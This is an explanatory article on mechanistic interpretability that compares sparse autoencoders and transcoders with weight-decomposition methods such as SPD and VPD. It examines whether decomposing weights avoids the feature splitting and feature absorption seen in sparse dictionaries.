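# Does decomposing a network's weights avoid feature splitting and feature absorption?

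## What is decomposed: activations or weights

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the numbers inside a trained neural network produce its outputs. A language model contains millions to trillions of these numbers, so researchers usually start by breaking the network into parts small enough to study. One of the two main approaches decomposes the *activations*, the numbers the network computes while it processes a particular text. The other decomposes the *weights*, the numbers that stay fixed after training and that the network applies to every text.

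Most of the successful work so far decomposes activations, and the standard tools for this have two known defects. When a researcher allows more parts, a broad part tends to split into several narrower ones (feature splitting). A general part can also fail to activate on some cases where it applies because a more specific part covers them instead (feature absorption). Researchers who decompose weights say their parts follow the network's actual mechanisms, so the number of parts should not grow just because the method allows more. Judging that claim requires knowing what each method decomposes and under what constraints.

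### Activations, weights and neurons

A language model represents each token (a word or a fragment of one) as a list of numbers, called its activation vector. Much of the evidence about weights comes from a small four-layer model whose activation vectors have 768 entries. Each layer multiplies the vector by weight matrices, applies a nonlinear function, and adds the result to the original vector. Attention blocks use these steps to move information between tokens. MLP blocks (multilayer perceptrons) work on one token at a time. They multiply by one matrix, apply a simple function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, and then multiply by a second matrix. A neuron is one entry in the vector between the two matrices.

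*Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, a post from Goodfire, an interpretability company whose researchers do much of the weight-based work, compares activations to a program's runtime variables and weights to its source code. The comparison captures the main difference, that activations change with every input while weights stay fixed. It makes weights sound a little more readable than they are, since source code comes with named functions.

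Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to study a network neuron by neuron. The usual explanation is superposition, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, define as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input, such as "is written in French". For example, five features can share a two-dimensional space if their directions point to the corners of a pentagon. Reading one feature then also picks up some signal from its neighbours, but if few features occur at once, a later ReLU can remove most of this interference.

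### Sparse dictionaries

A sparse dictionary method starts from the idea that the useful directions outnumber the neurons, and tries to learn a long list of them. The basic version is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train to rebuild an activation vector x from a few active entries of the list. In the notation of *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026):

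f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here σ is a function such as ReLU, and x̂ is the rebuilt vector. Each entry of f(x) is the activation of one *latent*. A latent has an encoder direction (its row of W_enc), which determines how strongly it activates on x, and a decoder direction (its column of W_dec), which it adds to the output in proportion. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early paper on the method, trained the whole thing on a two-part objective:

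loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖f(x)‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the sum of the sizes of all the latent activations, and the coefficient α sets the strength of the penalty. Raising α gives fewer active latents and a less accurate reconstruction of x. The number of latents active on one input is called L0. Some newer SAEs drop the second term and fix L0 directly by keeping only the k largest activations and setting the rest to zero.

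The SAE objective depends only on the activation vectors at one place in the original network and includes none of that network's weights. If two networks produced identical vectors there but used them differently, the same training run would return the same dictionary for both.

A *transcoder* partly fixes this. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, kept the architecture but changed the target, so the transcoder predicts an MLP block's output from its input.

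loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z(x)‖₁

Here TC(x) is the transcoder's output, z(x) is its latent activations, and λ has the same role as α. Each latent's encoder direction is in the space of the MLP's inputs and its decoder direction is in the space of the MLP's outputs, so each latent describes a small step of computation. For one latent in GPT-2 small, the tokens that best fit the encoder direction were fragments of European surnames, mostly Polish, such as "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski".

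A *per-layer transcoder* (PLT) approximates a single MLP block. In a *cross-layer transcoder* (CLT), each latent takes its input at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. These dictionaries can be large; *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses PLTs with 163,840 latents each.

A transcoder, however, is a new, wider network that imitates the original using its own weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) object in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that this makes it hard to relate the transcoder's account of the computation to the original network's parameters, or to edit those parameters predictably.

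How closely a transcoder's latents match the neurons of the MLP it replaces depends on the layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, checked 13 open-source transcoders for latents whose encoder and decoder both align with a single neuron. Such latents were common in late layers and activated often. Across Google's Gemma models, their share of late-layer activity rose from 57.9% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 82.8% in the 27-billion-parameter one. The standard complaint about neurons is therefore too strong for late layers. Early layers had few such latents. The remaining latents, which are what a transcoder adds beyond the neurons, varied more from one training run to the next.

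### Cutting up a weight matrix

Weight decomposition begins with a matrix W that training has already fixed, and looks for pieces that add up to it. In the most recent version of the method, from Bushnaq and colleagues' 2026 paper, this reads

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + U_C V_Cᵀ + Δ

Each term U_cV_cᵀ is a *subcomponent*, a matrix of rank one. Given an input x, it outputs U_c multiplied by the dot product of V_c and x. Researchers describe this as reading direction V_c and writing direction U_c. The introduction *making sense of parameter space decomposition* points out that a rank-one matrix can only write along its U, whatever the input.

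The last term, Δ, is the *leftover component*: whatever the subcomponents fail to account for. It guarantees that the sum is exact.

Some mechanisms need more than one subcomponent. If a network stored the time of day as the angle of a vector in a plane, a "three hours later" operation would be a rotation, which has rank two and so needs two subcomponents. Researchers can group these into one *component*. In general, a component is a vector in the space of all the network's weights, so it can span several matrices. There may also be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which is how the method handles superposition. For example, the matrix that compresses five features into the pentagon has rank two, but five subcomponents, one for each feature, describe it better than two would.

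There are infinitely many ways to write a matrix as such a sum. To choose among them, the method assumes that any one input uses only a small part of the network. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* gives the example of the stored fact that Paris is the capital of France. Deleting that fact from the weights should not change the model's output on a prompt that has nothing to do with Paris.

A trained function predicts a *causal importance* g between 0 and 1 for every subcomponent at every token, because measuring g directly would take far too many trials. A value of 0 means the subcomponent can be removed freely at that token, and a value of 1 means none of it can be removed. L0 here is the number of subcomponents with g above zero. In the 2026 paper, the predictor is larger than the network being decomposed. It is a transformer with eight layers of width 2,048, while the network has four layers of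 width 768.

The predictions then face a test. Each subcomponent gets a *mask*, a number that multiplies it:

m = g + (1 − g)r, with r anywhere between 0 and 1

Each subcomponent's mask can take any value from its importance g to 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 therefore stays in full, while one with g = 0 can be partly or fully removed. The leftover Δ always has importance 0. Multiplying every piece by its mask and adding the results gives a new matrix, and the network with the new matrices has to produce nearly the same output as the original.

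The masks may delete all of the unimportant pieces, none of them, half of each, or any mixture, and the output is supposed to stay the same in every case. The method's developers credit this requirement with preventing feature splitting.

### A two-by-two example

Suppose the whole network is one matrix, and someone proposes to write it as two rank-one pieces, P and Q:

```
W            P            Q
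[ 4  2 ]  =  [ 3  3 ]  +  [  1 -1 ]
[ 2  4 ]     [ 3  3 ]     [ -1  1 ]
```

P reads the direction (1, 1) and writes (3, 3). Q reads (1, −1) and writes (1, −1). The leftover Δ is zero.

| Input | P gives | Q gives | W gives | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (6, 6) | (0, 0) | (6, 6) | P only |
| (1, −1) | (0, 0) | (2, −2) | (2, −2) | Q only |
| (1, 0) | (3, 3) | (1, −1) | (4, 2) | both |

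This is a good decomposition if the data contain only the first two inputs. On (1, 1), P has importance 1 and Q has importance 0, so L0 is 1. The output is (6, 6) whether Q is multiplied by 0, 0.4 or 1.

One could also split W into its two columns, which are also rank-one pieces that add up to W. But on the input (1, 1), the first column contributes (4, 2) and the second contributes (2, 4), so both are needed. Both are also needed on (1, −1), so L0 would be 2 on every input, and the method would select P and Q instead.

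If the inputs are instead (1, 0) and (0, 1), the columns are the better decomposition, even though the matrix is the same, because each input uses only one column but needs both P and Q. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, make the general point that weights alone do not specify which pieces correspond to mechanisms the model uses. A weight decomposition therefore describes a network together with a dataset, which is somewhat weaker than the source-code comparison suggests.

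The example also shows what Δ is for. Suppose training has so far found only a weaker P, which writes (2.5, 2.5). The missing part is in Δ, so the output on (1, 1) is still correct when Δ is present. But Δ has importance 0, so the masks can remove it. The output then drops to (5, 5), so training has to move the missing part into P.

In a real network, a piece can also be removable even though its V matches the input and its U changes the next vector. This happens when a later operation, such as a ReLU, removes the change before it reaches the final output. The test measures the effect on the final output, so it counts such a piece as unimportant.

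### Three versions of the method

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (January 2025), Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). They used components that each spanned the whole network. For each input, they estimated from gradients how much each component mattered, kept the k components with the highest estimates, and trained the sum of those components to reproduce the original output. Two more loss terms pushed the components to add up to the original weights and to have low rank. APD worked on toy models, small networks whose mechanisms the researchers knew in advance.

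It also had limits. Every component took as much memory as the entire network. Researchers had to guess k, the number of active components, and a wrong guess produced a poor decomposition. The method also relied on gradient estimates of importance, which are often inaccurate.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) introduced SPD, which replaces APD's whole-network components with rank-one subcomponents. Each subcomponent of a 768-by-768 matrix takes 1,536 numbers to store, compared with 589,824 for the full matrix. SPD also replaces gradient estimates and the choice of k with the learned causal importances and masks drawn at random between g and 1. This change introduced the any-combination requirement, whereas APD tested only one combination per input, the top k. SPD recovered the known mechanisms in all the toy models from the APD paper and in two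 harder ones.

Random masks turned out to be too gentle a test for language models. When the team trained on them alone, a deliberate search could still find permitted masks under which the output was worse than random guessing. Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), from April 2026, adds that search to the training. It also adds a frequency penalty, since a single rank-one piece can still combine two unrelated mechanisms that are rarely in use together. The VPD loss has five terms:

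- The adversarial reconstruction loss compares the original output with the output under masks that an optimizer has picked to do as much damage as possible.
- The stochastic reconstruction loss makes the same comparison under random masks.
- The importance penalty grows with the values of g, and so favours having few important subcomponents on each input.
- The frequency penalty charges a subcomponent slightly more than proportionally for being important often.
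- The leftover penalty is the average squared entry of Δ, and it keeps Δ small.

Bushnaq and colleagues say these choices worked well enough in practice, but they are not confident that they are the best ones. They applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the embeddings (the tables that turn tokens into vectors and back). They started with 38,912 subcomponents across the model's 24 weight matrices, of which 9,972 ended up *alive*, meaning that their average importance was above one in a million. L0 was 205 per token, or about 8.5 per matrix.

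In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) have since decomposed only the weights that matter for chosen inputs, because fully decomposing a large model would take vast amounts of computing power.

The two families are not sharply separated. Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder can be written as a special case of weight decomposition in which each piece has a gate that depends on the input. Their own method also works on weight matrices, but it doesn't require the pieces to add up to W or the unimportant pieces to be removable in any combination. Those two requirements separate SPD and VPD from a transcoder.

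In both families, the researcher picks a size before training. For an SAE or a transcoder it is the number of latents, and for VPD it is the number of subcomponents. Nothing in the network indicates the right value. Shi and colleagues mention a dictionary of 34 million latents for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, of which roughly 12 million were live, and they caution that such figures describe the dictionary and do not count the model's features. If the researcher doubles the size, the method might find structure that the smaller run missed, or it might cut the same structure into finer pieces. In the two-by-two example, with room for a third piece, the third might stay empty, or P might break in two.

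## How sparse dictionaries split and absorb features

In a larger sparse autoencoder, some of the extra latents capture structure that the smaller dictionary missed, and others result from feature splitting, which divides existing latents into finer pieces. Feature absorption is harder to notice because an affected latent looks correct on nearly every example that a researcher would think to check.

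### One latent for base64, then three, then many

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) first described splitting in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They trained SAEs of increasing size on a one-layer transformer whose MLP has 512 neurons. The smallest SAE, with 512 latents, has one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. That latent seems to activate on every token of a base64 string. The SAE with 4,096 latents has three for base64, and the one with 16,384 has many more.

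The three latents looked like duplicates at first, but one activates mostly on letters inside base64 strings and another mostly on digits. These two predict nearly the same next tokens, except that the digit latent gives much less weight to another digit. This is probably because of tokenization, since two digits in a row would have formed a single token. The third latent had no obvious rule until the researchers noticed that it responded strongly to a token that decodes to six spaces. It activates on base64 strings that encode ordinary text. The split therefore revealed a distinction the model makes that nobody had thought to look for.

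Another family of latents activates on the word "the". In the smallest dictionary, one latent covers "the" in mathematical prose and makes words like "denominator" and "remainder" more likely. The 16,384-latent dictionary has a machine-learning version that promotes "dataset" and "classifier", an algebra version that promotes "quotient" and "subgroup", and a physics version that promotes "gauge" and "Lagrangian". Latents from a coarse dictionary can merge as well as split in a finer one, so the refinement does not form a neat tree.

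Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an idealized set of true features. Smaller dictionaries would then represent those features with fewer, broader latents. If so, splitting is harmless and even convenient, because a researcher can pick the level of detail and treat a small dictionary as a summary of a large one.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) looked for a canonical set of units and did not find one. By their definition, a canonical set is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). Their main evidence comes from eight SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with sizes doubling from 768 latents to 98,304.

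To test completeness, they inserted single latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. Testing every combination would take too long, so they used the pattern they saw in these tests to set a threshold. A latent counts as novel if its decoder direction has a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every decoder direction in the smaller SAE.

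By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE were novel. One of them activates on the phrase "make sure". The smallest SAE's squared error is 3.29 where this latent is active and 2.70 elsewhere. The other 879 latents, more than half, mostly represent information the smallest SAE already captured. Extra latents continued to reduce the squared error in larger SAEs. It fell with every doubling in size, from 2.72 to 1.14, while the number of active latents stayed between 35 and 44.

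One experiment tested whether the latents of a large SAE are atomic by training a second, smaller SAE on their decoder directions. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to reconstruct each of the 49,152 directions. It split the latent for Albert Einstein into latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German and words starting with a capital E, among others. Given only descriptions of these smaller parts, a language model picked the correct original latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

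The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, though. Much of the Einstein latent's direction may be specific to Einstein, so the result doesn't show that latents in large SAEs are only sums of latents from smaller ones. The finding about size is firmer, because each increase in width across these eight SAEs produced a dictionary that did more than repeat the previous one.

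### Nested concepts

One reason a sparse dictionary can always use another latent is that concepts contain narrower concepts. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example from an SAE for Google's Gemma-2-2B model, in which one latent activates on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that start with a capital "L".

Suppose the model represents "starts with L" by a direction p, "lowercase" by c₁ and "uppercase" by c₂. All three have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Half of the inputs are p + c₁ and half are p + c₂. The best dictionaries of each kind then compare as follows (the latents point along the directions shown, whatever their length):

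| Latents | Squared error | Active per input |
|---|---|---|
| p + ½c₁ + ½c₂ | 0.5 | 1 |
| p + c₁ and p + c₂ | 0 | 1 |
| p, c₁ and c₂ | 0 | 2 |

Going from one latent to two removes the error without reducing sparsity, because each input still activates one latent. The three-latent dictionary represents the letter separately from its case, which is probably how a person would describe the situation. But it needs two active latents on every input and is no more accurate, so the two narrow latents score better on the training objective even when there is room for all three.

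Leask and colleagues give an example of feature splitting in which the extra latents add no information. If a network represents three colours and three shapes, six latents can describe every coloured shape, with two active at a time. Nine latents, one for each combination, need only one active at a time, so a larger dictionary will tend to contain a "blue square" latent in place of "blue" and "square". The "blue square" latent is a refinement of both "blue" and "square", which may be one reason why splitting does not form a neat tree where each latent has a single parent.

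Representing 100 colours and 100 shapes separately takes 200 latents, but representing every combination takes 10,000. A dictionary could therefore grow far beyond 200 latents without representing any new colour or shape.

This is a difficulty for the conjecture about true features. The distinction between kinds of base64 string looks like a real discovery, and "blue square" looks like an artefact of the penalty, but both make the reconstruction sparser or more accurate, which is all the SAE objective measures. Telling them apart requires looking at what the network does with the activations. Bricken and colleagues found that their finer latents go with different predictions, which is some evidence that the model uses these distinctions. But this doesn't show whether the model handles "the" in algebra as one thing or as "the" plus algebra.

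### Features with more than one dimension

Splitting can also happen without a hierarchy, if a single concept needs more than one dimension. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) shows that the months and the days of the week each form a ring in the activations of the language model Mistral-7B. Moving an activation around either ring changes the probabilities the model assigns to the month or day names.

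In a simple example, the inputs lie on a circle of radius 1, and a dictionary has N latents whose directions are evenly spaced around it. Only one latent may be active at a time. Reconstruction error is largest for inputs halfway between two neighbouring directions, at an angle of π/N from each. Even with the best scaling of either direction, the error for these inputs is sin(π/N).

| Latents (N) | Worst error |
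|---|---|
| 4 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 0.38 |
| 16 | 0.20 |
| 32 | 0.10 |
| 64 | 0.05 |

Each doubling of the number of latents roughly halves the error, but no finite number eliminates it, even though the circle is one simple object. If two latents could be active at once, four would be enough to rebuild every point exactly, with one for each direction along the two axes because activations cannot be negative.

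Dalili and Mahdavi prove a general version. Suppose a feature fills d dimensions, its vectors have length t, and at most k latents may be active for it, where k is smaller than d. To keep the error below ε, the dictionary needs at least

C · (t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

latents, where C is a constant that does not depend on ε. For the circle, d is 2 and k is 1, so the exponent is 1 and the bound grows in the same way as the numbers in the table. A three-dimensional feature with one active latent has an exponent of 2, so halving the error multiplies the bound by four. For a six-dimensional feature the factor is 32. Once k reaches d, a set of d directions is enough and the feature no longer has to split. (The theorem allows negative coefficients, which is why it needs d directions here and the example above needed twice as many.)

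So splitting is unavoidable under the theorem's conditions, which include that the feature takes a continuous range of values, at least within some small region. If the weekdays were seven exact points on a circle, they would need only seven latents, and splitting would end there. In real text, each weekday's activation presumably also varies with context, so it would not be a single point.

The other condition is that fewer latents are active than the feature has dimensions. The GPT-2 SAEs that Leask and colleagues trained have around 40 active latents per token, and representing the circle of months takes two. Those 40 also have to represent everything else about the token, but the geometry doesn't force an SAE to use only one of them for the month.

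The sparsity penalty pushes a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to split features. A point at 45 degrees on the unit circle has a summed activation of 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41 if two axis latents represent it, but only 1 if a new latent points straight at it. In a second theorem, Dalili and Mahdavi show that adding any direction in the feature's space that is not already one of the axes lowers the average loss, even though the axes can already reconstruct every point. This holds when the penalty is the sum of activations (the L1 penalty) and is not strong enough to keep any axis latent off on every input. They do not show it for TopK SAEs, which fix the number of active latents directly.

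One experiment tested TopK on artificial activations whose true dimensions were known. When the number of active latents was cut from 64 to 32, the number of latents that accounted for 90% of a 16-dimensional feature rose from about 32 to about 647. For four-dimensional features, the count stayed near 8. This is roughly what one would expect from the first theorem, since a tight limit on active latents affects high-dimensional features first. The proposed remedy is to apply sparsity to groups of latents, so that a feature can use several dimensions but count only once toward the limit.

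### When the parent latent goes silent

In the lowercase and uppercase example, every token belonged to one of the two children, so the two narrow latents covered the parent completely. Most parents are not fully covered this way. For example, many words start with S, but a dictionary has room for a separate latent for only some of them.

Let p now stand for "starts with S" and c for "is the word *short*". As before, both have length 1 and are at right angles. The child implies the parent, so an input is either p alone or p + c, and c never occurs without p. There are two latents for two features, which leaves enough room for the obvious answer. But there are two ways to rebuild p + c exactly:

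| Dictionary | Activations on p + c | L0 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate: p and c | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Merged: p and (p + c)/√2 | 0 and √2 | 1 | 1.41 |

On p alone, the two dictionaries do the same thing and cost the same. The merged one is therefore cheaper overall, and its reconstruction is just as good. It only works, however, if the parent latent stays off when the word is "short", because otherwise the output would contain p twice. The encoder has to arrange this:

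```
                 parent latent     child latent
encoder reads    p − c             √2 · c
decoder writes   p                 (p + c)/√2
on p             1                 0
on p + c         1 − 1 = 0         √2
```

This is feature absorption. The parent latent does not activate on "short", and the child latent carries the parent's direction there instead. The parent's decoder is still exactly right, but its encoder misses some tokens that start with S. The tokens that activate the parent all start with S, so one has to check the tokens on which it is inactive to find the error.

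Training can reach this state gradually. Chanin and colleagues consider a parent encoder p − δc and a child decoder c + δp, where δ ranges from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The reconstruction is perfect for every value of δ. If the decoder directions have length 1, the L1 penalty on p + c is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which falls from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.62 at δ = 0.5 and 1.41 at δ = 1. In their own calculation, the child's decoder can grow longer, so the penalty falls to 1. In both cases, the penalty falls continuously as δ moves from the correct solution to the absorbed one. The average reduction is proportional to how often the child occurs.

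A larger dictionary does not fix absorption, because the smaller one could already represent the correct solution, but that solution had a higher training loss. Enlarging the dictionary probably makes absorption worse, since each additional narrow latent, such as one for "short", "snake" or "seven", can also absorb the direction for S.

To test this explanation, Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four latents on artificial data containing four orthogonal features in a 50-dimensional space. The SAE recovered all four features when they occurred independently. When feature 1 could occur only alongside feature 0, the SAE produced the pattern in the code block above but still recovered the two unrelated features.

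Absorption also occurred without strict nesting. When feature 1 occurred on its own 5% of the time, the latent for feature 0 activated at 0.67 on the combined input instead of about 1. Varying the strength of feature 0, the parent, had a similar effect. Its latent activated at 0.22 when the parent had full strength and didn't activate when the strength dropped to 0.75. The researchers call this partial absorption, and it means a parent latent can be unreliable without being completely off.

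### Measuring absorption with first letters

Testing for absorption in real language models requires a concept whose true cases are beyond dispute. Chanin and colleagues chose the first letter of a word. They gave the model a few solved examples followed by a prompt such as "dog has the first letter:", and recorded the activations at the word itself. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that finds a direction for each letter, and used it as the standard for what the activations contain.

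Most of their SAEs come from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Gemma-2-2B, and have roughly 16,000 or 65,000 latents. They also trained their own SAEs on two smaller models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

The central example is latent 6510 in layer 3, which looks like a detector for words that start with S. It performs fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81 (a measure that combines false alarms and misses, where 1 is perfect), but it does not activate on the token "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of that word, activates instead. Its direction is only about a fifth as well aligned with the probe for S as that of latent 6510, but it activates about five times as strongly, so it adds about the same amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction.

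Two interventions confirmed that the model uses the information about the letter S in latent 1085, the "short" latent. Removing this latent hurt the model's ability to name the letter far more than removing any other latent did. The effect disappeared when the researchers first took the probe's direction out of latent 1085 and then repeated the removal.

They turned this case into a general measure with four steps:

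1. Find the main latents for a letter. Start with the latent that classifies best and add another as long as it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. Ordinary splits, such as lowercase and uppercase L, pass this test and so do not count as absorption.
2. Collect the words on which all the main latents are silent although the probe gets the letter right.
3. For each of these words, estimate how far removing each latent would reduce the model's preference for the correct letter over the others.
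4. Count the word as absorbed if one latent's effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0 and its direction has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words that the probe correctly assigns to the letter. The researchers chose the thresholds by inspecting cases, so the exact rates depend somewhat on judgment. The measure also undercounts absorption, because it misses cases in which several latents share the parent's direction or in which the parent activates weakly. It stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it outputs the answer.

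Absorption appeared in every SAE tested, including hundreds from the public collection. The rate was higher in wider dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents per token. Changing the sparsity mostly replaces one kind of error with another. When few latents are active, first-letter latents tend to be right when they activate but miss many words. Allowing more active latents reduces the misses but adds false positives. None of the SAEs identified first letters as well as the probe.

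Later work measures absorption with a revised method. The benchmark SAEBench drops the removal step and directly calculates how much each latent contributes along the probe's direction, which makes the results more consistent across layers (Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili, 2025, *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*). On the first-letter benchmark, Dalili and Mahdavi report full absorption of 21.4% for a GPT-2 SAE with 24,576 latents and 17.0% for a Mistral-7B SAE. A broader score, which also reflects main latents that activate too weakly, was 66.1% for the Mistral SAE. If that is typical, main latents that fail to activate are only part of the problem.

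For someone using the dictionary, absorption is worse than splitting. A pair of latents for lowercase and uppercase L is easy to find and combine, but a latent for "starts with S, except for some words" doesn't show which words are missing. Chanin and colleagues point out that a latent that seems to track deception could likewise fail to activate on some kinds of deception, and its top examples would not show the gap.

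### A second meaning, and a doubt about hierarchy

"Absorption" has since acquired another meaning. In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) study when a dictionary does better by dropping the child features and keeping only the parent. They call this parent absorption. For example, "apple", "banana" and "pear" collapse into a single direction for fruit. This is closer to the reverse of splitting than to the "short" case, where the child takes over the parent's direction and the parent stops firing.

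Their model has a parent direction v of length 1. Each child is v plus a part of its own, which has length α and is at right angles to everything else. Suppose k children are active at once and each active latent costs λ. Coding the children separately gives a perfect reconstruction at a cost of λk. Using only the parent costs λ for the one latent, plus an error of α²k for the details it leaves out. The parent is cheaper when λ exceeds

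λ_c = α²k/(k − 1)

With α² = 0.25, this boundary is at 0.5 for two active children and 0.375 for three, so blurring children together becomes favorable sooner when more of them occur together. With only one active child there is no boundary, because the child's own latent incurs the same penalty as the parent's and makes no error. The first-letter task has one word per token, so this second kind of absorption would not be expected there, although the first kind clearly occurs.

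A direct comparison of costs on artificial data agreed with the formula to within 15% in all 30 settings, but this is mostly a check on the algebra. Trained TopK SAEs are a better test, and they switched within one step of the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. The other four settings all had families of 16 children, and there the dictionary kept the parent alongside some of the children's own parts.

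The evidence from a real model is more mixed. The team preregistered a prediction for Pythia-160m, a small language model: children should more often stay separate in families with a higher boundary, giving a correlation of −0.6 or lower. The measured correlation was +0.41. They traced this to an effect of family size, developed a different statistic on the same 50 families, and tested it unchanged on new ones, where the correlations were −0.605 in layer 6 and −0.914 in layer 11. The second test is fair, and it suggests that family structure affects the dictionary. But the calculation uses family size in place of the number of children active at once, so the result is weak evidence on whether this particular formula holds.

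One weak point of the account with p and c is its assumption that the child is a special case of the parent. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, examined 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B on the first-letter task and treated each latent as the set of tokens on which it activates. They found that 99.99% of absorbing latents are incomparable with the parent latent, meaning neither set contains the other.

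This figure is less striking than it sounds, because an absorbing latent by definition activates on tokens where the parent does not, so its set of tokens can hardly lie inside the parent's. The more informative result is that about half of the tokens on which these latents activate do not start with the letter. In one SAE, the latent for S fails to activate on 682 words that start with S. A latent for the fragment "st" activates on 306 of them instead, but it also activates on "estanding", so it overlaps with "starts with S" without being a special case of it. The parent is imprecise too, since it responds to something more like "has an S near the start".

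Most absorbing latents stand for whole words or stems. Each accounts for only about 1% of the parent's misses, but together they account for 50% to 71%. This fits the idea that many narrow latents each absorb a small share, even if few of them are proper sub-concepts.

The mechanism also seems to differ between types of SAE. In the calculation with p and c, the parent is inactive because its encoder subtracts c. In the TopK SAEs of this experiment, the parent's encoder usually gives the missed word a positive score, but enough other latents score higher to fill all the available places, so the SAE sets the parent to zero.

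## The argument that weight components cannot split

A sparse dictionary's training objective allows extra latents whenever they make the reconstruction sparser or more accurate. Researchers who decompose weights argue that their methods cannot add components this freely. Bushnaq and colleagues write that VPD does not suffer from feature splitting "either in principle or in practice". Experiments are needed to test whether it splits in practice. The argument that it cannot split in principle combines three claims: a network can hold only a limited number of mechanisms, the components must add up to the network's weights, and the unimportant components must be removable in any combination. The first two claims are weaker than they look, so the argument depends mostly on the third, the ablation requirement.

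### What is wrong with a finer dictionary

Bricken and colleagues treated splitting as a choice of resolution, which may be fine for cataloguing what a model represents. But researchers who decompose weights want to describe what the network computes, and extra latents complicate that description. Braun and colleagues point out that more latents mean more connections between them, even when the layer in between is very simple. For a layer that only copies its input, 1,000 latents on each side give up to a million connections to describe, and 10,000 on each side give up to 100 million.

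Goodfire similarly objects that larger SAEs describe a model in ever finer detail without approaching a most concise explanation. Unlike SAEs, transcoders are meant to capture the model's computation, but Bushnaq and colleagues argue that transcoders' wider layers let them implement computations that the original architecture could not. Weight components are the network's existing parameters expressed in new coordinates, and any subset of them adds up to weights that the same architecture could run.

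Researchers at Anthropic, who have relied on transcoders themselves, share part of this complaint. They write in the Transformer Circuits Thread that transcoders "shatter" a model's computation into very small pieces. The resulting computation can be less efficient than the model's own, with splitting and absorption as side effects. When they studied how a model adds numbers, for example, the transcoder latents behaved like entries in a lookup table.

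A toy model in the Transformer Circuits Thread shows that a transcoder trained on data with repeated inputs can produce the right outputs by a different mechanism from the network's. The task is to take the absolute value of each entry in a vector, which a network can do exactly with two neurons per entry, as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Suppose the training data repeat one vector with three nonzero entries. Copying the network's method takes three active latents for that vector, while a latent that responds only to that vector can produce the whole output alone. The sparsity penalty favours the single latent, although no part of the network corresponds to it.

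### How many mechanisms fit into a network

A space with D dimensions has only D directions at right angles to each other, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with D, so a dictionary can contain far more than D directions. According to the counting argument, the number of mechanisms is more limited because the network has to store each one in its weights. Bushnaq and Mendel's *Circuits in Superposition* (2024) states that a network cannot specify more operations than it has bits to specify them in. Braun and colleagues take the parameter count as an upper limit on the number of mechanisms.

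Bushnaq and Mendel also tried to show how close a network can come to this limit. They described a way to compress many small networks, each with its own task, into one large network that has fewer neurons than the small ones combined. It works only if few of the tasks are in use at once. Their original calculation was wrong for networks with several layers, where the noise built up too fast, and *Circuits in Superposition 2* fixes it with a changed construction. If the small networks have width d, the large one has width D, and z small networks are active at a time, the number that fits is at most about

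T ≈ D² / (z²d²)

Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, doubling a layer's width quadruples both the number of circuits it has room for and its number of weights. The number of features the layer could store without computing anything from them grows exponentially with width.

The construction relies on several assumptions, including that inactive circuits tolerate a little noise. It shows what a network could do, but trained networks may do something else. However, *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) independently supports the general idea of a limit by deriving information-theoretic limits on how many features a given number of neurons can process.

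The limit is probably real but very loose. One MLP matrix in the 67-million-parameter model measures 768 by 3,072 and has 2,359,296 entries. A matrix with a single nonzero entry has rank one, so up to 2,359,296 rank-one pieces can be linearly independent. Over all 24 matrices the limit is 28,311,552, about 2,800 times the 9,972 subcomponents that VPD kept alive, so a method could split each of those into a thousand pieces without exceeding the limit.

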